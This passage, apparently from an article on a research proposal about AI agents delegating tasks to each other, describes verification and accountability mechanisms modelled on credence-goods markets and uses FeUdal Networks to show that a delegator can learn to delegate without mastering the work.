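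Other parts of the proposal resemble the conditions that make markets for credence goods work. Whoever takes on a task would show certificates of skill, have a record of past work and agree in advance on how to verify the result, with automatic penalties for breaking the agreement. The proposal is largely meant for AI agents that hire each other, and it hasn't been tested as a whole. The researchers also accept that for short, low-stakes tasks with a predictable outcome, these arrangements could cost more than the task is worth, so it makes sense to skip them.

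One of their examples shows that a delegator can learn to delegate without learning the work. In an AI design called FeUdal Networks, a "manager" sets goals for a "worker" that carries them out. Because the manager gets a score for the results and can try many times, it learns which goals lead to good results without mastering the worker's actions. An employer who tracks thousands of customer support chats is in a similar position, but a shop owner who files one tax return a year would have to rely on somebody else's records.
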